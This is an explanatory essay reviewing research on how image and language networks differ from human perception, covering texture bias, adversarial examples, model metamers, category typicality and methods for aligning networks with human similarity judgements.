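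*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports other problems. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so a network has much more texture than shape to pick up. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. The first problem makes a large difference. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background, the scores of ordinary networks rose about as much as they do after training on repainted pictures.

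Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one cue at a time. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

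| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture because the network with basic training depended most on local shape. But their title claims slightly more than their results support. Smoothing the texture reduced that network's accuracy by a fifth and barely affected people's, so the network depended on texture more than people did. The two tests also measure different things, because a network may follow texture when the cues conflict and still perform fairly well without it.

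Both tests suggest that the early networks relied on small details more than people do, but that their architecture did not make this inevitable. Better training removed much of the difference. CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote, matched people most closely.

### Patterns that only the network uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network misclassifies it. Unlike texture, the alteration is often imperceptible to people. In the best-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

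A change can be this small because a network adds up a very large number of values. Suppose a score is the sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, a person can't see the difference, but the score rises by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of "gibbon" against "panda", this multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Real networks are not this simple, but small changes can build up through their layers in a similar way.

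A picture altered to fool one network often fools other networks too, and they give it the same wrong label. This counts against researchers' early assumption that such errors came from random noise that one network had happened to memorise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the errors arise because photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the category very well but that mean nothing to people and that a tiny change can reverse.

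Their most striking experiment used training pictures that look mislabelled to a person. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, picked another category at random, such as "cat", and altered the photograph imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although anyone would say it showed a dog. Because the categories were random, nothing a person could see in the pictures predicted the labels. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The invisible patterns it learned from the pictures labelled "cat" must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

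In a second experiment, the researchers removed the non-robust features from the training photographs. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. This suggests that non-robust features improve accuracy, so training for accuracy alone favors networks that use them.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than any pattern in the data.

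### Artefacts or real patterns?

Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that non-robust features reopen Goodman's riddle. He points out that Quine's appeal to evolution supports trusting the predicates we find natural, but doesn't show that other predicates are not projectible. Networks may have found projectible predicates that we don't find natural.

In one way, these features are a more serious rival to our categories than grue, because we can check their predictions without waiting for a future date. Ilyas and colleagues checked them on photographs outside the network's training set, and most of the predictions were right.

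But a feature can predict something well without being a property of it. Buckner compares the non-robust features to artefacts, which are neither random noise nor part of the scene. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light came from, but the lens produced it. He also gives an example from his own cycling route in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine, with a jagged arc spreading across his field of view. During his time there this happened nowhere else, so the arc perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

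The other possibility is that the patterns are real and people cannot detect them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to us may look strikingly patterned to them. Buckner also discusses protein folding, where the network AlphaFold predicted folded shapes much better than earlier methods that people could understand. He speculates that its success may depend on complicated patterns spread along the whole protein, much like the non-robust features in images.

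He suggests working out which design choices produce which features. For example, engineers traced a checkerboard pattern that used to spoil computer-generated images to the step size of one operation in the network, then changed the operation. He also proposes triangulation, which means analysing the same data with very different methods and trusting a feature more if it keeps turning up. Another test is intervention, which means changing a feature to see whether anything in the world changes with it. Medicine for the migraine would not change the forest, but if changing one of AlphaFold's patterns let chemists produce a particular fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

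*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a way of training. These features worked well for networks trained on labels but were nearly useless under three ways of training without labels, while robust features worked almost as well as ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples made for one kind of training also rarely fooled networks trained in another way.

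That is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently good learner would find these patterns, but it doesn't prove that they are artefacts. A network may ignore a real property because its objective doesn't require it. The classifier in the study of rock photographs ignored the difference between red and green for this reason.

Intervention is harder to apply to everyday categories than to proteins. Neither adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog nor dressing the dog in a convincing cat costume turns it into a cat, yet shape is a good guide to cats. Buckner himself thinks that requiring causal power might be too strict for some sciences. He also notes that what counts as an artefact depends on somebody's purpose. Lens flares are often treated as artefacts, for example, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with them.

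Human and machine perception partly overlap even on images that fool networks. In a 2019 study that Buckner describes, Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled as objects. When people guessed which label a computer would choose, they were right well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone propose that the networks capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish between looking like something and being it.

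### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

An adversarial example shows that a network can treat two pictures differently when people see no difference between them. A model metamer is the reverse, a picture that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one but that looks quite different to people. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical.

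In the 2023 study *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one layer while it processed a natural image. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. They kept the result, called a model metamer, only if the network also gave it the same label as the original. When they matched a late layer, close to the network's final answer, people often could not recognise the object in the metamer. The study found the same with networks that recognise speech.

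Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks, which often failed to recognise them too. People were more likely to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. By Buckner's triangulation test, much of what each network ignored was therefore peculiar to that network and not a discovery about the world that people had missed. Training the networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognise.

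A later study, *MAME*, used people's responses to guide the search for metamers. It found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but less well on low-level ones. It suggests that the low-level mismatch arises partly because the first layer of ResNet-50 uses small, detailed filters and has none that respond to broad, gradual changes in brightness.

Metamers, which are images that a network represents identically but people see as different, are a serious problem for measures of representational alignment. A network could match people perfectly on every pair of natural photographs in a test and still represent a patch of coloured static exactly as it represents a photograph of a mug.

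### Is a penguin a good example of a bird?

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models make this kind of distinction. Their human data came from three classic 1970s psychology studies that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

When the items were grouped by how similar the models' representations of them were, the groups matched the human categories well above chance, even for fairly small models. But how close an item was to the name of its category correlated, in most cases, only modestly with how typical people had rated it.

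A model can assign items to the right categories but rank the wrong members as most typical. Suppose that the similarities to the word "bird" are 0.8 for "penguin", 0.7 for "robin", 0.6 for "sparrow" and 0.2 for "trout". Any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.6 separates the birds from the fish, but the penguin ranks as the most typical bird. This could cause errors about unfamiliar cases, because a model that generalizes from the penguin might fail to predict that a newly discovered bird probably flies.

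Shani and colleagues also found that the models' groupings were more compact than the human ones, by a measure from information theory. They suggest that models favour compression, while people keep distinctions that make their concepts more flexible. Less compact categories aren't necessarily worse, since people also use categories to plan and explain things, and the measure doesn't count those uses.

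One objection is that the main comparison took its representations from the models' input layers, where a word has the same list of numbers in every sentence. Most of a language model's processing happens in later layers. When asked, a model might well rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, even if its input layer doesn't reflect that difference. The result therefore shows that typicality is hard to read from the models' initial word representations, but it is weaker evidence about the concepts the models use to answer questions.

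### Training on human judgements

If networks lack a human bias, researchers can try to supply it. *To See Like a Human* (Beck, 2021) describes an early attempt by a group at Princeton, who collected 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small images. They trained classifiers on people's uncertainty instead of on one correct label, so a blurry animal might count as 70% deer. These classifiers made more human-like decisions and coped better with tiny changes to images that confused ordinary classifiers.

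*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a much larger attempt, which started from the problem that networks often get broad relationships wrong. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most image networks pick the cat, apparently because of the background colour and texture.

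The THINGS collection has millions of human answers to such questions, but they cover too few images to retrain a large network directly. It would overfit those images and lose much of what it had learned before. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They made a teacher. They took a network that had learned from captioned images, left it unchanged, and fitted a linear formula that turned its representations into ones that predicted people's choices. A penalty discouraged large departures from the original representations. The formula was fitted to estimated probabilities, such as 70% for the starfish, so it also captured how sure people were.
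2. They used the teacher in place of people. They sorted more than a million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. In this step training could change the whole network.

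The students' training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. If the teacher assigns three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.18. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

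The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on THINGS, where the noise ceiling was 66.7%. To test the students, the researchers collected new human judgements at three levels of detail:

| Kind of triplet | Before training | After training | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| three things of the same broad kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
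| two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The students could beat the human benchmark because the correct answer was the one most people chose. They improved most on broad distinctions. On fine distinctions, no student beat the 63% that the best network had scored beforehand. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. For broad distinctions, the correlation between how unsure a network was and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

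The researchers also looked at triplets where a student disagreed with a comparison network without this training. Every participant agreed with the student more often. This result is more persuasive than an average over all triplets, because any reasonable network gets most triplets right.

### Do the gains reach unfamiliar cases?

The human judgements were about the similarity of ordinary objects, but the new training also helped with other tasks. When networks had to learn each category from a single labelled photograph, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and one network's score on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times what it had been. All the networks also improved when the training and test photographs came from different subgroups of the same category, as if a network had to learn "dog" from terriers and then recognise poodles. They also improved by up to 9.5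 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that people recognise more easily than networks do.

These gains arose partly because the training changed which properties determined similarity. Before this training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. A network can learn the category "animal" much better from a single picture of a lizard if it already represents lizards and other animals as similar.

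These tests go well beyond the original judgements, but they all use natural photographs and categories that people had already named. Success on them doesn't show whether a student would still classify coloured static as a mug. The Princeton classifiers are more encouraging, because they became harder to fool with small alterations without being trained on altered images. A direct test would be to make new metamers and adversarial examples for the students and check whether people recognise them more easily than those made for the original networks. Reusing the old ones would make the test too easy, because they exploit the weaknesses of a different network.

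The paper also warns against copying people too closely, because human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions that nobody would want in a technical system. Its method treats two objects as equally similar in every context, whereas people's judgements of similarity change with context.

### Adding context

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tries to fix that last problem. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, the dog seems to be the odd one out if we think about vehicles, and the canoe if we think about animals. When people in the study had a picture of a deer as context, they chose the canoe as the odd one out.

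The method learns to produce a different set of weights for each context image:

similarity of i and j in context c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

The x's are the representations of the two images, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network calculates from the context. In a simplified version with two properties, "animal" and "vehicle", the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse and cart is (1, 1). With equal weights, the horse and cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If a deer in the context doubles the weight of "animal", the horse and cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2 while its similarity to the canoe stays at 1, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. Weights that change with context can therefore reproduce reversals such as the one Tversky found with Austria, but fixed weights cannot.

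The researchers compared three networks with and without the earlier training on human judgements. In the table, "refitted" means that they adjusted a network to the new task without using the context:

| Network | As it was | Refitted | Refitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| DINOv2, trained on human judgements | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| SigLIP, trained on human judgements | 57% | 60% | 69% |
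| ViT | 39% | 46% | 54% |
| ViT, trained on human judgements | 58% | 59% | 67% |

Context helped every network, including those already trained on human judgements. Once context was available, the training on human judgements made almost no difference for SigLIP, which had learned from captions, but still added 13 percentage points for ViT, which had learned from category labels.

These results can't show whether the gains would extend to unfamiliar cases, because the test questions came from the same collection as the million training questions and the same people had answered both. The researchers also built the triplets from a different task, in which people chose the two images most similar to a central one. They assumed that the two chosen images were similar to each other. The method can also reweight any direction in a network's space, whereas people seem able to shift their attention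 only between certain fixed dimensions, so it may predict people's choices without changing its weights the way people do.

### Putting a prior into a network

Training a network on human judgements passes on a bias indirectly, because the network has to learn the preference from its effects. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried a more direct method in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They worked on the structure of language, but the method could in principle also apply to categories of objects.

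Researchers began with a prior that assigned explicit probabilities to simple artificial languages. They drew many languages from it and had a network learn each one from a few examples. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights to make the next one easier to learn. By the end, the starting weights favoured the kinds of language that the prior made probable, so the network had acquired the prior without containing a list of hypotheses.

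The network could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples about as well as a Bayesian program that used the prior explicitly, and much faster. The two learners share a bias and have almost nothing else in common. But the prior was the researchers' theory of what makes a language easy to learn, so the network shares it with people only to the extent that the theory is right.

McCoy and Griffiths also trained the network on English that adults had spoken to children, which was far more complicated than any of the artificial languages. The network did slightly better than an ordinary one with the same architecture. So the prior helped even with language quite unlike the artificial languages used to instil it, but much less than it had helped with languages similar to them.
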